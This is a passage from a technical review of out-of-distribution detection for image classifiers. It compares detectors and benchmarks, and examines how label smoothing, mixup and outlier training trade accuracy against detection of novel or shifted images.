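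Newer post-hoc detectors are designed to make scores depend less on the particular network. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) sort the values in an image's last feature layer by size. They then replace the largest with the average largest value for known images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. This keeps only the order of the image's features. They compute the energy score from the new values with the usual formula.

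On a standard ImageNet test with the same type of classifier that OpenOOD used, ranked activation shift raised the energy score's average AUROC from 84.0% to 86.6%. SCALE, an earlier method that multiplies the features by a factor computed from each image, reached 90.4%. But on ConvNeXt, a more recent network, SCALE reached only 65.2%, compared with 84.9% for ranked activation shift and 80.9% for ReAct, an older method that caps unusually large features. SCALE's factor makes sense only if no feature is negative, and ConvNeXt has negative features.

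In principle, ranked activation shift could help with snowy cars. If snow dimmed every feature by the same proportion, their order, and therefore the score, would not change. Real changes of style are unlikely to be so uniform. The results above come from standard tests in which every known image is clean, so they don't measure how many shifted images the method would accept.

### Whether detectors respond more to style or to class

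Full-spectrum tests show that shifted images get low scores, but they don't isolate the cause. Images of new classes usually come from a different dataset, so they differ in style as well as class. *ImageNet-OOD* tries to separate the two, using 31,807 images from 637 classes that are not among ImageNet's thousand, all taken from the larger collection that ImageNet came from. The researchers removed classes that overlap with known ones or that people can't easily tell apart from them, such as "viola", which looks like "violin". The remaining images differ from ImageNet's in class but very little in style.

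They then compared this set with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. They used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet neighbour, and split both sets into 100 groups of images at similar distances. At equal distance, the energy score and two newer scores, ViM and ReAct, flagged familiar objects in a new style more readily than new objects in a familiar style, and the difference was statistically significant for all three.

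For example, the classifier correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and every score the researchers tried ranked the photograph above 99% of the novel images. When they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier gave the same label with 98% confidence, still higher than its confidence on 95% of the novel images. But the energy score now ranked the ostrich above only 84% of them, and ViM and ReAct ranked it above only about 61%.

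The researchers also applied detectors to networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so the detectors should perform at chance, with an AUROC of about 50%. They did so on the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs as novel and to rate noisy photographs as more familiar than clean ones. Some of the response to style must therefore come from how networks and scores process images, even without training.

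The most direct comparison sets each kind of known image against the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. The AUROCs are averages over 13 networks.

| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

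All nine scores in the study fell below 50% on renditions and sketches. Given a sketch of a known object and a photograph of an unknown one, each detector is more likely than not to score the photograph as more familiar. Maximum softmax probability held up best on every kind of shifted image. It had the largest drop of the four methods above in OpenOOD v1.5, but the two results may not conflict, because the nine scores here did not include SHE, GradNorm or MOS.

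Newer scores also lost their advantage on clean images. ViM beat maximum softmax probability by 88.9% to 84.6% on novel images from another source, OpenImage-O, but the two tied on ImageNet-OOD. ViM was probably responding to small differences in style between OpenImage-O and ImageNet, much as the style score did with MNIST, although OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare deciding whether an image is novel to the sorites paradox, about how many grains of sand you can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, an African bush elephant is only barely novel if the known class is "African elephant". They therefore measured how much each image differs from the known ones.

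Researchers split CLIP's features into two halves, one with information about the object and one with information about style. They found the rotation of the features that makes this split by using captions that differed only in the object or only in the style. They then took more than 11 million images from the larger collection behind ImageNet and measured how far each half was from its near neighbours in ImageNet. They sorted the images into eight levels of semantic shift (distance in the object half) and eight levels of covariate shift (distance in the style half), which gave 64 groups. They tested eight detectors on each group that had enough images, treating the whole group as novel.

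Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. Nearest-neighbour distance gained the most, at 6.6 points per level. The exceptions were GradNorm, which gained about 1.3 points per level, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the features and gained 0.8. Covariate shift had a much smaller effect and usually lowered AUROC. Maximum softmax probability lost about two points per level of covariate shift, so an unusual style made new objects slightly harder to detect.

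This seems to contradict *ImageNet-OOD*, but the photographs covered a narrow range of styles. Long and colleagues suggest that the mild changes in them mainly blurred the features that reveal an object's class. They then used an image generator to produce pictures in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass. On these, stronger covariate shift raised the AUROC of five of the eight detectors. Mahalanobis distance gained 2.9 points per level of covariate shift and 2.7 per level of semantic shift. The levels are not on a common scale, so these gains can't be used to tell which shift matters more, but they are evidence that a strong enough style can drive a detector's response.

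The study's design has two limitations. First, object and style are hard to separate in real photographs. There were 472,201 images at the lowest level of both shifts, but none with the lowest semantic shift and the highest covariate shift, the category for familiar objects in a very strange style. Second, every group counts as novel, so a detector that flags a picture for its papercut style is scored as correct. Flagging a papercut of a known object for the same reason would be a mistake, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

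Detectors also don't respond to every change in appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* studied a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign, using images with ink marks that were absent from the training set. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The researchers' explanation is that colour varies a lot in the network's features for ordinary lesions, and Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions with a lot of variation, so a large change of colour can add little to the distance. Across the two real sets of skin artefacts, the average gap between similar and dissimilar colours was 7.1 points for scores that use the network's hidden features and 1.5 points for scores that rely mainly on its output.

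### Whether a detector should accept every shifted input

So far, rejecting a known object in a new style has counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an oddly drawn dog "unknown", and a detector's output should match that judgement. Second, rejection wastes the classifier's ability to generalise, because a system usually withholds the classifier's prediction when the detector flags an image.

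The second reason is convincing only when the prediction is right. In the same researchers' full-spectrum test, the ordinary ImageNet network correctly labelled 54.4% of the clean and shifted images together, compared with 76.2% of the clean ones alone. A detector that accepted all the known images would let through a wrong label almost half the time, but the benchmark would count every acceptance as correct.

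Detectors can be judged on new-class detection, the usual goal, or on failure detection, Averly and Chao's goal of accepting only what the classifier labels correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* scores the same detectors on both. With clean and novel images, using the largest logit as the score works better than maximum softmax probability for new-class detection (80.5% versus 79.8%) but worse for failure detection (84.1% versus 86.9%).

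Maximum softmax probability beat all eight other scores at failure detection, on every combination of datasets in the comparison, but the largest logit does better at new-class detection. Both tasks require the detector to reject every novel image, and the researchers found that the two scores rank novel images almost identically. The largest logit does better at new-class detection because it gives higher scores to clean images that the classifier has mislabelled. This helps if the aim is to accept all known classes, but a system meant to catch mistakes should reject those images.

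The choice of goal changes the AUROC even more for shifted images. With ImageNet-R as the known set, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 48.0% for new-class detection and 76.1% for failure detection, even though the network and its scores are the same. The difference arises because the detector should accept misclassified renditions in new-class detection but reject them in failure detection, and many of them have low scores.

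The right goal depends on what happens to a rejected image. If the car hands control back to the driver, failure detection seems the better fit, because misclassifying a snowy car is dangerous too. New-class detection is useful when engineers want to collect examples of new classes to add to the classifier, since misclassified snowy cars among the rejected images would be a nuisance. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, earlier work often evaluated new-class detection but gave preventing failures as the motivation, which may be why the two goals became confused.

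*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* treats images with ink marks or colour charts as ones the detector should flag, even though the lesion still belongs to a known class. The classifier was about 20 points less accurate on images with purple ink than on clean ones, and 9 points less accurate with black ink. Hospitals can't filter these images out using their records, because the records don't mention the ink.

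The researchers considered whether detectors missed some ink colours only because the classifier handled them well, which would make the misses harmless. They found only a weak correlation (0.39) between the loss of accuracy and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, and concluded that the missed artefacts still matter clinically. This is a good reason to flag images where the classifier becomes unreliable, but a weaker reason to flag every image with ink, since many of those labels may still be correct. Flagging them all makes more sense if the ink hides what a doctor would need to see, because then even a correct label is partly luck.

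Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag shifted images of familiar objects. Zhang and colleagues criticise another evaluation library, PyTorch-OOD, because its tests favour detectors that flag images in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Flagging a corrupted photograph therefore counts as correct in PyTorch-OOD but as an error in Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark.

The invented test from the previous section shows how this choice can create or hide a trade-off. Its detector accepted 540 of the 800 correctly labelled shifted inputs, 60 of the 200 mislabelled ones and 200 of the 1,000 novel inputs. Suppose a second detector for the same classifier accepts 500 of the correctly labelled shifted inputs, 10 of the mislabelled ones and 100 of the novel inputs.

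| What the detector should do with shifted inputs | Errors on shifted inputs, first detector | Errors on shifted inputs, second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of them | 400 | 490 |
| Accept only those with a correct label | 320 | 310 |
| Reject all of them | 600 | 510 |

The second detector is clearly better at rejecting novel inputs. If the goal is to accept every shifted input, it makes 90 more errors on shifted inputs, and a researcher would report a trade-off. Under either of the other two goals, it is better on both novel and shifted inputs.

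## How training for accuracy can weaken detection

Retraining can make a classifier more accurate and still make its detector worse. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while many detection scores depend on how large it is. If a ten-class classifier gives an image a logit of 6 for "car" and 0 for the other nine classes, the top probability is 0.98 and the energy is −6.0. If the logit for "car" is 2 instead, the top probability is 0.45 and the energy is −2.8. The label is "car" both times, so a training method that turned every 6 into a 2 would not change accuracy.

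Detection gets worse when the logits of known images shrink more than those of novel images, because the two groups of scores then overlap more. Several popular techniques for improving accuracy have this effect. If the logits of both groups shrank equally, engineers would only have to lower the threshold.

### How soft labels shrink the largest logit

Ordinary training gives each image a hard label, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. If $y_k$ is the target for class $k$, the slope of this loss with respect to each logit is

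$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For the image with a logit of 6, the slope for "car" is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so training still pushes the logit up a little. Since the probability never quite reaches 1, the push never stops.

Label smoothing takes a small share of the target from the right class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and the usual strength of 0.1, the right class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The slope for the same image is now 0.98 − 0.91 = +0.07, so training pushes the "car" logit down. The push stops when the probability of "car" reaches its target of 0.91, which happens when its logit is about 4.5 above the others.

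Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and divides the label by area. A blend of 60% car and 40% truck has targets of 0.6 and 0.4. The network matches them when the "car" logit is only 0.4 above the "truck" logit. A blend such as 95% car and 5% truck looks almost like an ordinary photograph, but its "car" target is 0.95 instead of 1, so the network also learns to be less confident about ordinary photographs.

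Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when this shrinkage harms detection. Suppose the largest logit falls by a fraction $r_{\text{known}}$ on known images and by $r_{\text{novel}}$ on novel ones. A known image that used to outscore a novel one will still do so only if its original logit was larger by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1 - r_{\text{novel}}}{1 - r_{\text{known}}}.$$

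If known and novel images lose the same fraction of their largest logit, no pair changes order. But suppose known images lose 40% and novel ones lose 10%. The ratio of a novel image's score to a known image's then grows by a factor of 1.5. A known image that scored 10 now scores 6, which puts it below a novel image whose score fell from 7 to 6.3. Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup both reduced the largest logit more on known images than on novel ones in real networks.

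Research on classifiers that decline to answer when unsure suggests why label smoothing can weaken detection. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) studied such classifiers using only known classes. It found that label smoothing lowers the largest logit most on images the network is likely to classify correctly. *MaxSup* (2025) points to the same imbalance. Label smoothing penalises the logit of the correct class, so when the network mislabels a training image, the largest logit belongs to a wrong class and is not penalised. Images from new classes don't belong to any class the network knows, so their logits may plausibly avoid much of this penalty too, although neither paper tests this.

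Training on auxiliary outliers teaches a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes label smoothing as outlier training applied to the wrong images, since it makes the network slightly uncertain about known ones. In the paper's experiments, label smoothing improved accuracy but worsened detection at every strength, and detection worsened more with stronger smoothing.

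Mixup can also lead a network to give blended images nearly as familiar an energy as real ones, because the loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. Suppose the network gives an even blend of car and truck logits of 5 for both classes and 0 for the other eight. The two probabilities are 0.49 each, which almost exactly meets the target, but the energy is −5.7, close to the −6.0 of the clear photograph of a car. Xiong and colleagues found that their scores separated blended images poorly from novel ones, and that mixup also made blended images harder to separate from known ones. They argue that this brings known and novel images closer together. The top probability is 0.98 for the clear photograph but 0.49 for the blend, which may be why mixup usually harms maximum softmax probability less than energy.

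Krumpl and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet. They trained one version each with hard labels, mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2, a recipe from a widely used software library that combines mixup and CutMix with label smoothing and other techniques. In the FPR95 columns, the novel inputs are photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection.

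| Training | Clean accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct | Average AUROC, 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% | 89.1% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 74.3% |

Each increase in accuracy came with worse detection on all three measures. The features changed along with the logits. The average length of the feature vector fell by about a quarter with mixup, by half with CutMix and by two thirds with TorchVision 2. The final layer computes logits by multiplying features by weights, so shorter feature vectors tend to give smaller logits. Detection with ReAct worsened most because the pattern of unusually large features it relies on had largely disappeared.

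### Accuracy on noisy images against detection of house numbers

The comparison above uses clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues also measured shifted accuracy, using CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. As baselines for their own method, which learns from unlabelled deployment data, they tested three techniques meant to help a classifier generalise: mixup, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (VREx). IRM and VREx treat the training data as coming from several environments, such as different cameras or hospitals. IRM is designed to learn features on which the same final layer works best in every environment, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments. The detector used energy in every case, and the novel inputs were photographs of house numbers.

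| Training | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.84% | 75.05% | 35.59% | 90.96% |
| Mixup | 93.30% | 79.17% | 97.33% | 18.78% |
| IRM | 90.85% | 77.92% | 63.65% | 90.70% |
| VREx | 91.35% | 76.90% | 55.92% | 91.22% |

All three techniques raised accuracy on shifted inputs by two to four points, but they also caused the detector to accept many more house numbers. With mixup, the detector accepted nearly all of them, and a random house number scored as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image about 81% of the time.

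IRM and VREx, by contrast, improved shifted accuracy with almost no change in AUROC, but they raised FPR95 by 28 and 20 points respectively. The likely reason is that both networks became worse at classifying the hardest clean images. The ordinary network mislabels about 5% of clean images, and IRM mislabels about 9%. Mislabelled images tend to have low scores, so the threshold has to be lower to accept 95% of clean images, and more house numbers are accepted too. A problem confined to the lowest-scoring images has little effect on AUROC. However, AUROC doesn't stay stable on every novel dataset. On cropped photographs of scenes, VREx raised FPR95 from 8.3% to 51.5% and also lowered AUROC from 98.4% to 91.6%.

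These results are weaker evidence about causes than they look, because Bai and colleagues downloaded the ordinary network but trained the other three themselves on a different schedule. The networks therefore differ in more than the named technique. Their mixup results for texture photographs and for one set of scene photographs are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in at least one of them.

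A better-controlled comparison also found that mixup weakens detection, but its smaller effect suggests that the earlier result was unusually large. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* added mixup to its own training procedure for CIFAR-10 and averaged five runs. Clean accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. The energy score's AUROC on house numbers fell from 94.6% to 78.9%, a large drop but still far above the earlier 18.8%. Across six novel datasets, the average AUROC fell from 94.5% to 83.5% for energy and from 93.4% to 87.8% for maximum softmax probability.

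The same paper also reports tests in which the known and novel classes came from the same or very similar collections, such as six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four. Mixup did not hurt detection in these tests, where the average AUROC for energy went from 90.3% to 90.6%. Mixup may mostly remove a detector's response to unfamiliar style, which adds little to the AUROC when the collections are so similar. If so, part of what the detector loses is the ability to tell datasets apart, which the full-spectrum tests showed can both help and hurt.

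The effect on detection depends on the score as well as the test. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) found that mixup lowered average AUROC by 15.3 points for energy and 3.6 points for maximum softmax probability, but raised it by 2.5 points for nearest-neighbour distance. Label smoothing can also help distance scores. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that it pulls the features of each class closer together, so novel images stand out more from their neighbours.

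An older paper, *On Mixup Training* (2019), recommended mixup for detection. In its experiments, mixup made networks trained on STL-10, another small set of photographs, noticeably less confident on images from unseen classes. But this helps detection only if confidence on images from known classes falls by less. The paper also used top probabilities as its scores, and mixup tends to harm these less than it harms energy scores.

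### Fifty-six ways to train one network

Krumpl and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether training for accuracy weakens detection. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and none tuned for detection. Because the architecture and dataset are the same, differences between the versions should come from training. The training methods included data augmentation, adversarial training (learning from images altered to fool the network), pretraining such as contrastive learning, and improved recipes that combine many techniques. They tested each version with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight novel datasets, which ranged from classes closely related to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

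Among versions with accuracy up to the ordinary network's 76.19%, the more accurate ones tended to detect novel images better. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, where 1 means that the two orders agree perfectly and −1 means that they are opposite. At or above the ordinary network's accuracy, the correlation was −0.082. Over the whole range it was 0.04, so without splitting the data, there would appear to be no relationship.

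A correlation of −0.082 is very weak and does not show that each gain in accuracy worsens detection. But it is weak partly because the researchers pooled the results of every detector on every kind of novel dataset, and the large variation among these hides differences between networks. Krumpl and colleagues also list each network's average AUROC. Among the 27 networks at least as accurate as the ordinary one, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about −0.58. That is a clear decline, although many of the 27 use similar recipes and so are not independent evidence.

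Individual networks are more informative than either correlation:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% | 40.2% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% | 55.1% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% | 57.9% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% | 69.1% |
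| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

AugMix and AutoAugment, which alter images without softening the labels, improved both accuracy and detection. They were the only two of the 56 with a better average AUROC than the ordinary network, and they beat it by less than a point. All ten improved recipes had a worse average AUROC than the ordinary network, by 2 to 15 points. Detection seems to depend on which techniques produced the accuracy. Two of the improved recipes, A1 and A1h from the timm software library, have practically the same accuracy but differ by nine points of AUROC. AugMix and mixup also have almost equal accuracy but differ by more than five points. The researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy and detection within either the augmentation group or the improved recipes.

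The effect also depends on the detector. In an analysis of variance, the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, while the network alone explained about 10% and the detector alone about 7%. How hard the novel images were to detect explained the most, at 34%. When the researchers left out the hardest images, the combination's share rose to about a third.

SCALE and ReAct, which both adjust the features, declined sharply on the more accurate networks. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, hardly declined, and one detector based on softmax outputs did not decline. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, so a detector that is sensitive to training can still be a good choice on most networks. Several of the leading detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, did their best or nearly their best on the ordinary network. Researchers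 usually develop and test detectors on that network, and Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods have become over-specialised to it.

Krumpl and colleagues compare detection with clean accuracy, so their study cannot by itself establish a trade-off with shifted accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) provide some of the missing data in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which reports the accuracy of 48 ResNet-50s on corrupted photographs, renditions, sketches and other difficult images. Krumpl and colleagues adapted their own set of 56 networks from this collection. TorchVision 2 was the most accurate of the 48 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find unusually hard, but it has the second-lowest average AUROC of the 56. So at least one network combines excellent accuracy on difficult images with poor detection.

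Gavrikov and Keuper also found that networks that did well on one test usually did well on the others, except for tests on images redrawn with artistic filters or altered to fool the network. Clean accuracy is therefore a rough guide to shifted accuracy in this collection, but it can't replace a plot of shifted accuracy against FPR95 for all the networks.

### Finding and repairing the cause

Xiong and colleagues started from the same puzzle. The second version of TorchVision's ResNet-50 is over four points more accurate on ImageNet than the first, but its AUROC is about 12 points lower. Other architectures in the library, including transformers, show the same pattern.

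To find the cause, the researchers trained small networks on 200 ImageNet classes and added one part of the new recipe at a time. Detection changed little when they erased random patches of an image, randomly varied properties such as brightness, trained for longer, adjusted weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or averaged the weights over time. Label smoothing and mixup made it much worse. With the largest logit as the score, mixup lowered AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0% and raised FPR95 from 46.9% to 57.8%, while raising accuracy by half a point. With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, no part of the recipe changed AUROC by more than about a point.

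The difference between the two scores suggested that most of the damage was in the final layer. The researchers therefore froze the features and retrained only that layer, using hard labels and no blended images, a method they call AugDelete. It takes little compute because the features need to be computed only once, and a fifth to a third of the training images is enough for the full benefit. The table gives results on the full ImageNet for the two original networks and the repaired one.

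| Network | Clean accuracy | Largest logit, AUROC | Largest logit, FPR95 | Nearest neighbour, AUROC | Nearest neighbour, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 76.2% | 83.0% | 53.0% | 80.6% | 52.5% |
| Version 2 | 80.9% | 72.8% | 84.8% | 79.9% | 55.1% |
| Version 2 with AugDelete | 80.3% | 83.1% | 63.1% | 79.9% | 55.1% |

Retraining one layer restored the AUROC of the largest logit to its old level and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The features of version 2 must therefore still contain much of the information that separates known from novel images, and the original final layer was not using it. But FPR95 is still ten points worse than for version 1, and NNGuide, a score that combines energy with similarity to training images, recovered only from 65.8% to 77.5% AUROC, against 86.7% on version 1. Xiong and colleagues attribute this incomplete recovery to damage in the features,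 which AugDelete does not change.

For a system that will run near 95% acceptance, changing the score works better than repairing the layer. Nearest-neighbour distance on the unmodified version 2 network has an FPR95 of 55.1%, eight points lower than the largest logit after AugDelete. Compared with the largest logit on version 1, this combination improves accuracy by almost five points and raises FPR95 by only two. Most of the apparent trade-off in this example comes from pairing the new network with an unsuitable detector.

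The researchers' other repair, AugRevise, changes the training itself. It drops label smoothing and trains on ordinary images with hard labels alongside the blended ones. This part of the method follows *RegMixup* (2022), which adds mixup to ordinary training instead of replacing it. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, *RegMixup* scored more than nine points higher in AUROC than plain mixup on house numbers. In Xiong and colleagues' test, it undid nearly all the harm from mixup, with an AUROC of 87.0% and an FPR95 of 48.0%, and was more accurate than either ordinary training or plain mixup.

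AugRevise adds a loss that pushes the energies of ordinary and blended images apart. If the larger share in a blend is $m$, training aims for

$$\sum_k e^{f_k(x_{\text{blend}})} = m \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

An even blend has $m = 0.5$, so its energy should be higher than the ordinary image's by $\log 2$, or about 0.7. This discourages the outcome described earlier, in which a blend of car and truck looks as familiar as a clear photograph of a car. The blended images then stand in for novel images. Training ends with AugDelete.

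On the 200-class dataset, AugRevise raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.7% and lowered FPR95 from 46.9% to 41.7%, compared with the original recipe. On full ImageNet, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.7% and FPR95 fell from 53.0% to 49.1%. Both measures improved, so AugRevise avoided the trade-off at that level of accuracy. But 77.7% is well below the 80.9% of TorchVision 2, and whether AugRevise could keep its advantage in detection at the higher accuracy is an open question. All of these accuracies are for clean images.

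### Whether better classifiers detect better

The idea that training for accuracy can weaken detection goes against an influential earlier result. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that more accurate classifiers were better at recognising new classes. On small image datasets with some classes held out of training, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, across several families of networks, it was 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

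They also improved detection by improving the classifier. Longer training, stronger augmentation, label smoothing and similar changes made a simple detector based on the largest logit competitive with much more complicated methods. Label smoothing may still harm detection on its own, since the other changes may have helped more than it hurt.

Vaze and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its top probability matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. With unlimited data, the usual training loss would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier. Vaze and colleagues reason that a network with lower test error should be closer to this ideal, so its low-confidence predictions should be a better sign that something is wrong.

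A classifier can be well calibrated and still detect new classes poorly. Calibration measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on the known classes, so it does not limit the classifier's confidence on an image of a new class, such as a deer. In the experiments in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, label smoothing improved both accuracy and calibration but made detection worse. Krumpl and colleagues found an overall correlation of only −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC, and adversarially trained networks accounted for almost all of it.

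A simpler explanation for much of the positive correlation is arithmetic. Known images consist of those the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. If $a$ is clean accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs novel}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{mislabelled vs novel}}.$$

For maximum softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 90.7% for correctly labelled images and 67.7% for mislabelled ones. If these two values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would add 3.7 points of AUROC, because fewer known images would be mislabelled and so hard to tell from novel ones. Going from 76% to 81% would add only 1.2 points, which the shrinking of the logits can easily outweigh. For GRAM, the two values are almost identical, at 89.7%, so its AUROC gains almost nothing from higher accuracy in this way.

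The two studies also varied different things. Vaze and colleagues mostly compared architectures, and the near-perfect correlation within the ResNet family comes from networks of different sizes. A larger network can become more accurate by learning better features, which also help to separate new classes. Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed, so extra accuracy had to come from training, and the most accurate recipes relied heavily on soft labels. Both findings can therefore be true. A bigger network trained in the ordinary way will probably detect new classes better, but adding mixup and label smoothing without changing the network's size will probably make detection worse if the score depends on the logits.

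*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes were positively correlated on small datasets and negatively correlated on large ones. Its comparison included networks trained with auxiliary outliers, which change detection for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary training for accuracy affects detection.

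Successful training can remove information that a detector needs through neural collapse as well as through soft labels. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. Clean accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing among trained networks that differ mainly in size and used similar training. When the training recipes differ, the only safe course is to test each network with the detector that will run on it. For heavy recipes, Krumpl and colleagues advise starting with scores based on distances or feature statistics.

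## How training on outliers can lower accuracy under shift

Training a classifier on auxiliary outliers often improves detection far more than switching to a better score. But it can also make the classifier mislabel familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, even if its accuracy on clean images hardly changes. A car in snow may look somewhat like the outliers, so a network trained to give them low confidence may also give the car low confidence or misclassify it.

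### Two ways to train on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on outliers so that a detector would also recognise anomalies it had never seen. Varied images and text are available in enormous quantities, so the outliers cost little to collect. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\Big].$$

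The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on known images. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the cross-entropy between the network's output and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. This cross-entropy reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network gives every class the same probability.

For an outlier, the target for every class is $1/K$, so the slope formula from the previous section gives $\alpha(p_k - 1/K)$ for each logit. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a logit of 6 for "car" and 0 for every other class. The probability of "car" is 0.98, so with $\alpha = 1$ its logit has a slope of +0.88, while each of the others has a slope of about −0.1. Training therefore lowers the "car" logit sharply and raises each of the other nine slightly.

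Energy fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced, uses the energy $E(x)$ instead of the probabilities. It starts from a trained classifier and adds $\lambda L_{\text{energy}}$ to the ordinary loss, where

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big].$$

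Training aims for energies below the margin $m_{\text{in}}$ for known images and above the margin $m_{\text{out}}$ for outliers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used margins of −25 and −7. With these margins, a known image with an energy of −20 adds 25 to the loss, and an outlier with an energy of −10 adds 9. A known image below −25 or an outlier above −7 adds nothing. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the gap between the two groups. The gap held steady, but the energies kept drifting, so they preferred two margins.

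The energy loss does not require the class probabilities on an outlier to be equal. An outlier with one logit of 7 and nine of 0 has an energy of −7.0, which satisfies the margin, although the network gives the top class a probability of 99%.

Early tests found little loss of accuracy on clean images. Besides the energy fine-tuning described earlier, Liu and colleagues tested outlier exposure on the same CIFAR-10 network. It also greatly improved detection, though the network still wrongly accepted 8.5% of novel images on average, more than with energy fine-tuning. The error rate on clean images was 5.2% before fine-tuning, 5.3% after outlier exposure and 4.9% after energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rose by at most about half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning keeps accuracy almost the same, which was true of the clean images they tested.

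### How the learned uncertainty reaches shifted inputs

Neither loss includes shifted images, so the network's logits for them depend on which features they share with the images it was trained on. If snow gives a car features that are common among the outliers, training on the outliers will also change the logits for the snowy car.

As with soft labels, lower confidence alone does not change a label. The snowy car from earlier had logits of 6, 3 and 2 for "car", "truck" and "bus". Its label changes to "truck" only if training lowers the "car" logit by at least three more than the "truck" logit.

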